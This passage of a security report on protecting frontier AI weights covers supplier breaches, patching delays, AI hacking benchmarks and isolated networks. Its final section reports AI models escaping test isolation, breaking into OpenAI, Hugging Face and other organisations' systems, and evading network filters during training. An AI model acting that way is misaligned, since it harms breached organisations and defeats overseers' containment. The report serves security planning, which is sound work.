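A supplier's own staff are another concern. In August 2025, ProPublica reported that an engineering team in China had maintained SharePoint for years. Screenshots of Microsoft's internal work-tracking system showed employees in China fixing bugs in the on-premises version, which Chinese hackers had exploited the month before. Microsoft replied that a US-based engineer supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that it was already moving the work to another location.

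ProPublica found no evidence that the team had any part in the attack. State hackers can find flaws without inside help, so the coincidence is weak evidence that the team was involved. But Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that people in China would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security forces. A lab cannot screen its suppliers' engineers for ties to foreign intelligence services the way it may screen its own.

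Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. US staff called "digital escorts" supervised them but often knew much less about the technology than the engineers did. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on those systems after ProPublica reported on the arrangement. An AI lab has less bargaining power than the Defense Department and may not learn who maintains the products it buys.

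### Keys and correspondence held by the supplier

When a user signs in, the identity provider issues a token, a piece of data signed with the provider's secret key. Other systems accept the token as proof of who the user is because of that signature, so anyone who gets the key can make tokens for people who never signed in.

In May and June 2023, a Chinese state-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. The Board counted 22 victim organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took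 about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made the business email service accept it too. The hackers could therefore access almost any Exchange Online account in the world. Strong passwords and hardware security keys would not have protected customers, because the hackers did not need to sign in.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. Staff received no alerts about the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

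The Board did not reach the same conclusion about cloud companies in general. Google records most of the credentials it issues, so it can recognise one that it didn't issue. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which limits how many customers a single stolen key can affect. The Board found that at least one major provider already used each of the practices it recommended. A lab can therefore choose a supplier partly by how it handles keys, although outsiders may find this hard to check.

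The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. It noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert that its own staff had written went off several times. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft offered only with a more expensive licence. The British victims did not have that log, so the UK's cyber security agency struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

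Customers also relied on Microsoft to explain the breach. In September 2023 it published a probable cause. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that account but did not correct the post until March 2024. Customers who believed the post would have thought the flaw had been found and fixed. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but when the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when they had done it. Whether they took other keys also remains unresolved.

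While the Board was at work, the Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's corporate email. The US government links the group to the same intelligence service as the SolarWinds operation. The hackers gained access in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024. They read the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Within a week of detecting the breach, Microsoft (2024) announced that it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code, customer environments or AI systems.

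Microsoft's January assurance about source code held for less than two months. By March, the company had found that the hackers were using information from the stolen email to get further, including into some source code and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

Some of the stolen messages contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the hackers tried to use them. In April 2024 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, called the risk to federal agencies "grave and unacceptable" in *Mitigating the Significant Risk from Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System*. Agencies had until 30 April, more than three months after Microsoft found the hackers, to reset exposed credentials and work out what else their emails had revealed.

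A lab's engineers presumably write to their cloud supplier about faults, new capacity and how they have set up their systems. A state that obtained those messages could learn a good deal about the lab's defences, even if none contained a password.

Identity providers have the same weakness in their support systems. In October 2023 an intruder used a stolen credential to get into the support system of Okta, a large identity provider, and could see files that some customers had uploaded. Okta's sign-in service was separate and unaffected, according to Bradbury (2023), in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. The separation seems to have protected Okta's most important system.

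### Tokens held by a connected service

One breach began with Drift, a website chat tool far less important than an identity provider. Companies used Drift, which Salesloft owned, to talk to potential buyers. Many connected it to the Salesforce accounts where they kept customer records, and Drift held tokens that let it into those accounts. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, hackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data. The hackers seem mainly to have wanted passwords and access keys left in the records, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's security researchers.

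The theft affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare (2025) lost the text of its customer support cases, in which it found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all, saw no suspicious use of them, and said that none of its services or infrastructure had been compromised. The Record reported that Palo Alto Networks also lost customer data. These companies presumably had better defences than most, but those did not cover a token held in a marketing tool.

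Okta used Drift too, and the hackers tried to use one of its tokens. The attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Anthropic's network source policies follow the same principle. Okta sells sign-in products and benefits from telling this story, but it admits that it can't apply this restriction everywhere because many suppliers don't offer it.

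The Record reported that the hackers had been in Salesloft's code account from March to June, before the thefts in August, according to the company's preliminary findings. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got in. In late October hackers stole tokens from a second supplier, Gainsight, and had access to more than 200 organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) lists controls that the company has demanded of its critical online suppliers since late 2023, including address restrictions and detailed logs.

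Neither theft is known to have involved model weights. The danger to a lab is indirect. If staff paste configuration details or credentials into a support ticket that a connected service can read, the lab depends on the security of the company running that service, which it may rarely consider.

### What large suppliers do better

Large suppliers can fix a problem for all their customers at once. Within eleven days of the State Department's warning, Microsoft had stopped its services from accepting the stolen signing key. The hackers almost immediately went back to phishing the same targets, which suggests that the fix worked. Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled every Drift token on 20 August 2025.

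Software that customers run themselves is much slower to fix. In March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting zero-days in Exchange Server, the version of its email product that organisations install on their own machines. The GAO reported Microsoft's estimate that about 400,000 customers were at risk. Each had to update its own servers, and hackers who had already got in could keep their access even after the update. The SharePoint attacks of 2025 also affected only the version that customers ran. These cases are a reason to prefer the cloud for a lab's ordinary email and documents.

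Suppliers can also see activity across their customers. After the State Department's call, Microsoft identified 21 more victim organisations, and in most cases nobody else could have done so. But some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them, so the FBI decided to contact every account owner it had identified.

Suppliers have a weaker record on detection. A security firm discovered the SolarWinds operation and a customer discovered the signing-key theft, while Microsoft took six or seven weeks to find the Russian hackers in its own email. Cloudflare learned of its loss from its suppliers six days after the thieves had finished. Breaches that suppliers stop early rarely become public, so these cases make suppliers look worse than they are. But the Cyber Safety Review Board observed that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers don't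 need to act. The public list of known flaws therefore understates the risk of using those systems.

A frontier lab could follow the State Department's example and write its own alerts using the supplier's logs. This combines the supplier's ability to fix problems with the customer's knowledge of what normal activity looks like, but it works only if the supplier provides the logs. The Board recommended that cloud companies include them at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Six months of logs would not cover all of an intrusion like the one at Littleton, which lasted about ten months.

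Large suppliers also attract attackers, because a state that breaches an identity provider can choose among all of the provider's customers. It can therefore justify spending far more on the provider than on any one customer. Researchers have linked Storm-0558 to a campaign against Google and other companies in 2009, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID sign-in devices. A group that has pursued sign-in systems for that long will probably continue. An OC5 operation could put much of its effort into a supplier before attacking the lab.

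These cases support using large suppliers for the ordinary office network, but not making a supplier's sign-in service the main barrier in front of the weights. A supplier's speed in fixing a problem is most useful when a lab can undo the harm done before the fix, and a lab can't undo the theft of its weights.

### Sign-in and keys near the weights

A separate sign-in system for the weight enclave, run by the lab, is the most direct response to the signing-key theft. A token forged with a commercial provider's stolen key might open an employee's mailbox, but the enclave would reject it. The drawback is that the lab has to run the system well.

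Giving an enclave its own sign-in system, instead of trusting a supplier's, reduces risk only if that system stops enough intruders. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a supplier breach that would open everything relying on its sign-in service, and a 20 per cent chance that an intruder gets onto the lab's ordinary network by any route. If the enclave trusts the supplier, its annual risk from a supplier breach is 2 per cent. If the enclave has its own sign-in system, reachable only from the ordinary network, and intruders who get that far defeat it one time in 20, the risk is 1 per cent. If they defeat it one time in five, the risk is 4 per cent, which is worse than trusting the supplier. The two options are equal at one time in ten.

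This comparison favors the supplier because it leaves out intruders who get past the supplier's sign-in without breaching the supplier. Still, a badly run private system is not a safe alternative. An air gap makes a much bigger difference, because an intruder on the ordinary network then has no connection to the enclave's sign-in system.

The stolen signing key let hackers read mail because Microsoft's service could open the mailboxes itself. A lab can keep its cloud provider from reading its weights by encrypting them before upload and holding the key in a hardware device that only the lab controls. An intruder who then got into the storage, through either the provider's sign-in service or its administrators, would be unable to read the weights without that key.

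The device that holds the key must not rely on the provider to verify who is requesting it, or a forged identity could both open the storage and release the key. A lab using rented machines also needs confidential computing to keep the provider from accessing the model while it runs, which moves some of the lab's trust from the cloud company to the chip maker. The Board recommended that cloud companies themselves use isolated key storage, but acknowledged that the usual hardware may not handle their scale. This matters less for a lab, which has far fewer keys to protect.

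The Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft's email could try any password they found in a message. Hardware security keys protect against this because a physical key can't be emailed. However, they do nothing against forged tokens, and they protect people's accounts, while many of the secrets in corporate email belong to programs. In 2011, hackers stole secrets from RSA, which supplied sign-in devices used by tens of millions of people, so a lab should prefer devices that create their own secrets and never give the maker a copy.

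Frequent re-authentication helps against stolen tokens, which the Drift hackers used for about ten days. An hourly limit like Anthropic's would have interrupted the thief at Cloudflare during the several days spent exploring the system, but it would still have left enough time to copy the support cases, which took just over three minutes.

For weights, an output cap makes the time limit much more useful. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief with one stolen session could take about 450 megabytes in an hour, or roughly 0.02 per cent of a two-terabyte model. A thief with the provider's signing key could make a new token every hour, so this measure depends on the enclave having its own sign-in system. The Board also recommended tying each token to a particular session or request, so that a copy would not work elsewhere, and replacing signing keys automatically, perhaps every month. If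 Microsoft had replaced its keys this way, a key from 2016 would not have worked in 2023.

Keeping connected services to a minimum helps defend against attacks like those through SolarWinds and Drift. After its breach, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, which it now replaces every week. A lab can review its connections in the same way before a breach, checking, for example, whether the sales team's chat tool needs to read support cases. Its office network will still have many connections, because staff depend on them.

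A lab can aim to run no commodity software near the weights, but monitoring tools are hard to give up. SolarWinds' Orion was a monitoring product, and its wide view of customers' networks was part of what made it valuable to the hackers who put malicious code in its updates. A lab that removes every such product from the enclave loses some of its ability to notice an intruder. It can write a small monitoring tool of its own, or run a commercial one with no outside connection and examine each update before installing it. Without an outside connection, the malicious Orion code could not have contacted the hackers, even if the lab had missed it when examining the update.

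## Whether patching can keep pace with attackers

A lab that examines each update before installing it leaves the underlying flaw open in the meantime. This delay is usually acceptable for a machine with no outside connection, but often not for a document server or remote-access device that faces the internet, because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. People who think hardened commercial products are good enough to protect weights therefore assume that suppliers can issue fixes, and customers can install them, about as fast as attackers can exploit the flaws.

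### The SharePoint fixes of July 2025

The SharePoint campaign that reached the US nuclear weapons agency is a useful test of whether patching can keep pace with attackers, because Microsoft and CISA dated their notices. Most of the dates below come from Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) and *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), and from CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025). CISA also keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and sets federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing each one.

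| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Hackers make the earliest attempts that Microsoft later traced. |
| 8 July | Microsoft's monthly update includes a first, incomplete fix. |
| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to spread ransomware. The Energy Department dates the first effects on its systems to this day. |
| 19 July | Microsoft publishes a warning but has no complete fix. |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency fixes one version at a time, finishing with SharePoint 2016 on 21 July. |
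| 20 July | CISA adds one flaw to its list, with a deadline of 21 July. |
| 22 July | CISA corrects its account of which flaws hackers were using and adds two more, with a deadline of 23 July. |

Agencies running SharePoint 2016 received their emergency fix on the day of the first deadline. Microsoft had first told customers, in a notice preserved in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), that no patch was available, and had offered only temporary protections. Updating could not fully protect customers until 20 or 21 July, depending on their version, and the Energy Department was already affected by then.

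Other reports give later start dates for the attacks. Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA urges to immediately patch Microsoft SharePoint flaw*, dated them from 18 July. Palo Alto Networks' *Active Exploitation of Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerabilities* put the start in mid-July and described a rapid increase in attacks after researchers published working demonstrations of the flaws. These dates are probably compatible with Microsoft's, because Microsoft was looking back for the first attempts, while the others seem to have been describing the wave of attacks that defenders noticed at the time.

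It is unclear whether installing Microsoft's 8 July SharePoint update promptly would have kept the hackers out. CISA's first alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53770)* (2025), said that hackers were exploiting a new flaw. Two days later, CISA said they were exploiting two older flaws, which the 8 July update had partly fixed, and that nobody was actively exploiting the newer ones. But it kept CVE-2025-53770 on its list of exploited flaws. GeekWire's *Microsoft grapples with another high-profile security incident* reported that hackers had found ways past the July update, although customers who had installed it and followed Microsoft's other advice were less likely to be affected.

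GeekWire's version seems more likely, since it fits both the list and Microsoft's rush to release emergency fixes. If so, prompt updating reduced the risk, but even a very diligent lab would have been exposed for nearly two weeks.

### Intruders who stay after the update

An update fixes a flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. In 2025 hackers copied the secret keys that SharePoint servers use to recognise their own data. Like the signing key stolen from Microsoft in 2023, these keys kept working until somebody replaced them. Microsoft also found that one of the hacking groups had set up other ways to keep its access once customers fixed the original flaw.

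CISA told organisations to change the keys both before and after installing the update. They also had to search their servers by hand for signs of intrusion, because some of the malicious files were hard to detect automatically. A lab that had left a server open for even a day would have needed to treat it as possibly breached.

A year later, in July 2026, CISA (2026) warned that hackers were exploiting three more flaws in on-premises SharePoint and stealing keys again. This time it advised organisations to find and remove the intruders' tools before changing the keys, since any tools left behind could steal the new ones. According to UC Today's *CISA Sounds Alarm Over Active Microsoft SharePoint Attacks*, CISA had by then listed 11 exploited SharePoint flaws since late 2021, or roughly one every five months. It had added the latest three within about three months.

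Microsoft's July 2026 monthly update fixed 622 flaws across its products, according to Field Effect's *Microsoft July 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses Exploited SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2026). Hackers had already exploited one of them, in a sign-in product. Another could have let a program running on a virtual machine take control of the physical computer underneath, a risk for anyone who rents space on shared machines. The day after the update, Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting another of the SharePoint flaws. Security teams have to work out which few of the 622 fixes are urgent, and may have to change their priorities within a day.

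### Weeks to patch, hours to exploit

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of security breaches covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. They accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

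Organisations also took longer to fix flaws completely, averaging 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Tenable reports the same 11-day rise but calls the measure a median. An organisation that took 43 days to install the emergency SharePoint fix of 20 July 2025 would have finished on 1 September, about a month after federal responders arrived at the Kansas City plant.

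The typical organisation also had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. The average number of flaws open at once is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. Arrivals grew by a factor of about 1.5 and the time open by about 1.34, so the typical backlog roughly doubled in a year. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same flaws.

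The published figures for attackers are vaguer. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) says that attackers now need hours instead of months. It does not explain how Verizon measured this, and its headline wrongly treats the 31 per cent of breaches that began with exploited flaws as the share that involved AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attributed the change more to slow patching than to AI, though they expected new models to make it worse.

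These averages cover organisations of all kinds, and a frontier lab should do much better. For example, Anthropic planned to cut off devices that fall behind on critical updates. But a lab can't install a fix that its supplier hasn't written, and a 43-day average doesn't include the days when attackers knew about a flaw but the supplier didn't.

### What AI has changed

Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the largest change, which is that AI models can now find software flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a new programme, Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that make or maintain important software so that they could fix such flaws before attackers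 found them.

A programme like Glasswing gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack a comparable model. Contractors had already used Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks that April. If a state had stolen the weights, it could have searched for the same flaws without restrictions or a time limit. The programme's success therefore depends partly on keeping the weights safe.

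The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how well models can carry out a whole intrusion by themselves. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

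AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy followed many of the usual best practices and had no planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run without human help.

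| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and median cost both fell by about 60% between the two Astra models. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

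Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Nobody was defending the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so the models did not need to avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company's security team might notice the intrusion well before the 15-hour mark, though the intruders at MITRE and Littleton went unnoticed for months.

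The safeguards don't restrict anyone running a stolen copy, and other attackers might use open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed to about four months on some tests and seven on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the gap stays in that range, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. AISI warned, however, that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

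OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion.

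The results are less one-sided for finding unknown flaws in real products. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges based on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. If the Elite challenges resemble what the best state teams do, those teams still had an advantage over GPT-6 Astra. The comparison did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

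### What this does to RAND's levels

RAND's experts scored attackers' capabilities in 2024, and a measure generally goes on a security level's list if the attackers at that level score above 1. For example, if OC3 criminals scored 1 at finding a new flaw in a hardened product and an OC4 state operation scored 3, the measures against such flaws would go on the SL4 list. If AI then raised the criminals' score to 2, those measures would move down to SL3, but a lab still using the 2024 SL3 list would not know that it needed them.

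The aim of SL3 would stay the same, but its listed measures would become less adequate for achieving it. A lab could implement every measure and still become less secure against criminals each year, even if its own defences never got worse.

Persistent attacks used to require a large staff, but they are getting cheap. An OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 59 median Zero Energy runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. If each run had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting into a much better-defended network, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99⁵⁹). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the same model would tend to fail for the same reasons, and defenders might well notice after the first few.

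AI cyber capability is growing so quickly that a fixed list is hard to maintain. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year.

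AI could also weaken labs' own security commitments. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop the few non-state groups that can develop new zero-day attacks. If AI gives that ability to many more groups, the company will have to either defend against them too or exclude more attackers than it originally intended.

Some OC4 capabilities are not getting much easier to acquire. A model can't obtain legal cover from a government or tamper with a shipment of chips, though it may help with the planning. Measures that don't depend on flaws staying hidden should also stay effective longer. A cable limited to 25 kilobits per second is no faster for a skilled attacker. This favours the second view, since an air gap and a hardware output cap lose less of their value as attackers improve than a well-patched server does.

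### The reply that defenders have the same models

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and so far they have more public results than attackers do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, although Horne thought one was a real prospect in the coming months.

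The British government has tried this on its own networks. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical, and the government extended it to live systems. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to check a test copy of its research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. AISI studies AI hacking, so less specialised organisations probably have at least as many problems to find.

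The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control the systems and can change them, though it says they will need investment and discipline to realise it. But its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's program acts on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the company's remote access, so somebody has to weigh each change and answer for it.

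Horne's agency is describing an advantage that defenders could have after years of work, while Chismon is describing defenders' position now, so the two officials don't really contradict each other. Frontier labs have to protect their weights during the transition, so Chismon's account is more relevant to them.

The figures for fixes count what developers have issued, but a fix protects customers only after they install it. A thousand Linux fixes in a month, or 622 from Microsoft in one day, add to a backlog that Verizon found customers were already clearing more slowly. The Center for Internet Security says some programmes that paid outsiders to report flaws have shut down because they couldn't cope with the volume of reports.

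Much depends on whether the supply of old flaws runs out. If most of the flaws AI is finding have been in code for years, each fix removes one for good, and widely used software should eventually become much harder to break into. Horne blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, which fits this account. If new code adds flaws as quickly as AI removes them, the fixes will have to continue indefinitely. For now, both cases produce the same number of fixes per month, so that number can't show which is happening.

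A lab has some advantages over other customers. It can test its network with its newest model before outsiders have access to that model. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the NCSC now advises installing fixes within hours, and a lab can pay for engineers to do this. But it has much less influence over the code of the products it buys, so if Microsoft needs two days to write a fix, even a lab with a perfect patching team has to wait.

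A lab could also switch the product off while it waits for a patch. In July 2025 CISA told organisations that couldn't turn on a particular protection to disconnect their internet-facing SharePoint servers. Losing a document server for a few days would harm a lab far less than losing its weights, provided staff could keep working. Disconnecting on 19 July would have protected a lab until the emergency fixes were ready, but it would not have removed an intruder who got in during the previous twelve days, before Microsoft had warned anyone.

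## Whether a frontier lab can work on a separated network

A lab can do without a document server for a few days, but it needs the machines that hold its weights nearly all the time. Putting those machines on a network that outsiders and office software can't reach would protect them, but it would also make work harder for the people who use them, much more in some jobs than in others.

### The jobs that touch the weights

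| Job | Connection the work needs | What separation would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and code in, mostly in batches | Stand-ins for the web and other online tools |
| Research on trained models | Code and test material in, results out, every day | Slower experiments and fewer people with direct access |
| Internal use | Staff requests, plus the company's files and systems if the model is to act on them | Much of the model's usefulness at work |
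| Public service | A constant connection to the internet | Most customers, unless hardware lets out answers but not weights |

Training is probably the easiest job to cut off from the internet, because a lab can gather the text and code in advance and nobody outside needs to use a half-trained model. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed, is harder to cut off because some of the tasks involve searching the web or installing software. A lab that removes the internet has to give the model something else to practise on, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, calls building "an offline world". A copy of the web goes out of date, and a model that has practised only on the copy may do worse on the live web, but a lab can accept these drawbacks.

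Research needs more traffic in both directions. Many researchers can work by sending the model questions, but those who study its inner workings or retrain it need the weights themselves. Some of RAND's interviewees wanted to cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. If two authorised people must be on duty in the enclave at all hours, each site needs at least nine people working 40 hours a week (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4), before allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites would need 27, which would leave hardly anyone to do research. This supports the interviewees who called such a cut infeasible, at least for a lab that studies its best model at several sites. A lab that only stored a model could manage with far fewer people.

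AI agents make the staffing problem worse. OpenAI once had 10,000 of them work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If each agent wrote one short program an hour and a person took six minutes to check it, the lab would need 1,000 reviewers on duty. A lab can't work at this scale if people must review all the code that runs near the weights. The SL5 draft lets agents experiment in its less restricted outer zone, where the lab has to rely on confining them.

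A lab's model comes into contact with its office software during internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that during internal use the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code, internal systems and messages on Slack, a commercial chat product. OpenAI regards this stage as a major change in risk.

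The weights can stay on protected machines while requests and answers cross the boundary. But a model that reads messages and changes code sends a lot of data across it, and staff would lose much of the benefit if the lab blocked that traffic.

OpenAI also isolates a model most strictly while it is unsure how the model will behave, and relies more on the model to behave well once it has passed tests. This timing makes sense for containing a model that might misbehave, but not for preventing theft, because a foreign intelligence service would want the weights at least as much after the tests as before. The controls against theft therefore have to stay in place when the model's confinement ends.

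### How low an output cap can go

A two-terabyte model takes about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. Because a lower rate makes theft take proportionally longer, a lab wants the lowest rate that its legitimate work allows.

For a research enclave that rate can be quite low, because people read slowly. Suppose 1,000 researchers each take out five megabytes of text a day, which is more than 800,000 words, far more than anyone could read. Together they would need five gigabytes a day, or about 0.46 megabits a second, which is less than half of a 1 megabit per second cap. RAND's SL4 example is about 40 times stricter than that cap. For a two-terabyte model it allows some 270 megabytes a day, or roughly 45,000 words for each researcher. That would be enough for text, but not for images, large data sets or detailed records of a model's inner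 workings, so anyone who studies those would have to do the analysis inside the enclave.

But if a public service gives a billion 500-word answers a day, at six bytes a word, it sends out three terabytes a day, one and a half times the size of the weights. A cap on outbound data high enough for that traffic would let a thief who could use the whole allowance take the weights in 16 hours. The lab would then have to depend on software that distinguishes answers from weights, or on a sealed module that releases only answers. RAND knew of no existing example of such a module.

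RAND based its report on models that customers need to reach online at almost any time, and noted that this limits how far a lab can isolate them, "at least in the commercial context". Its interviewees disagreed about output caps, possibly for this reason. Some thought a cap would barely disturb legitimate work and others thought it would be ruinous. They could both be right if the first group had a research enclave in mind and the second a public service.

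A lab could also send out less data by serving fewer people. If 10,000 vetted users each asked 100 questions a day, the answers would come to three gigabytes a day, or about 0.28 megabits a second. OpenAI already reserves some strong abilities for approved users, through one programme for cyber defenders and another for life scientists, though it does so to prevent misuse. A lab could offer its most dangerous model in the same way, under a fairly tight cap on outgoing data, and leave its older models on the public service. It would give up most of the income from its best product. Karnofsky counted such restrictions among the measures that would slow a lab about as much as a pause.

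Because of 2026 work on compressing model weights, a lab should set its cap with a wide margin. The tenfold margin that RAND advised already reduces the 185 days to less than 19.

### Isolated machines that reached the internet

In mid-2026 two leading labs learned that test environments they meant to isolate could reach the internet. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them offline and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is now tightening access to model weights and isolating its test environments more strictly.

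One of the weak points was a commercial product that OpenAI ran inside its network to supply software packages to the test machines. Enterprise software is hard to remove from an isolated network because researchers need some way to install programs, and whatever they use tends to have a connection to the outside. In August OpenAI said that it had reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

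Anthropic's failure had a more mundane cause. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation environment online, and some of Anthropic's models then gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic gave a fuller account covering four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, and the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

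The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That is probably right, but a company with a large security staff still went about seven months without knowing that a supposedly closed environment was open. A lab needs to keep testing, from the inside, whether its isolated machines can reach anything.

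At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also found mistakes in how it set up its own test environments. Models had used some of them, though without compromising anything outside. Anthropic added an automatic check for unexpected internet access, which blocks the model's action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's controls failed a second time on 20 September, after it had strengthened them. A model in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. TechSpot covered the incident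 in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

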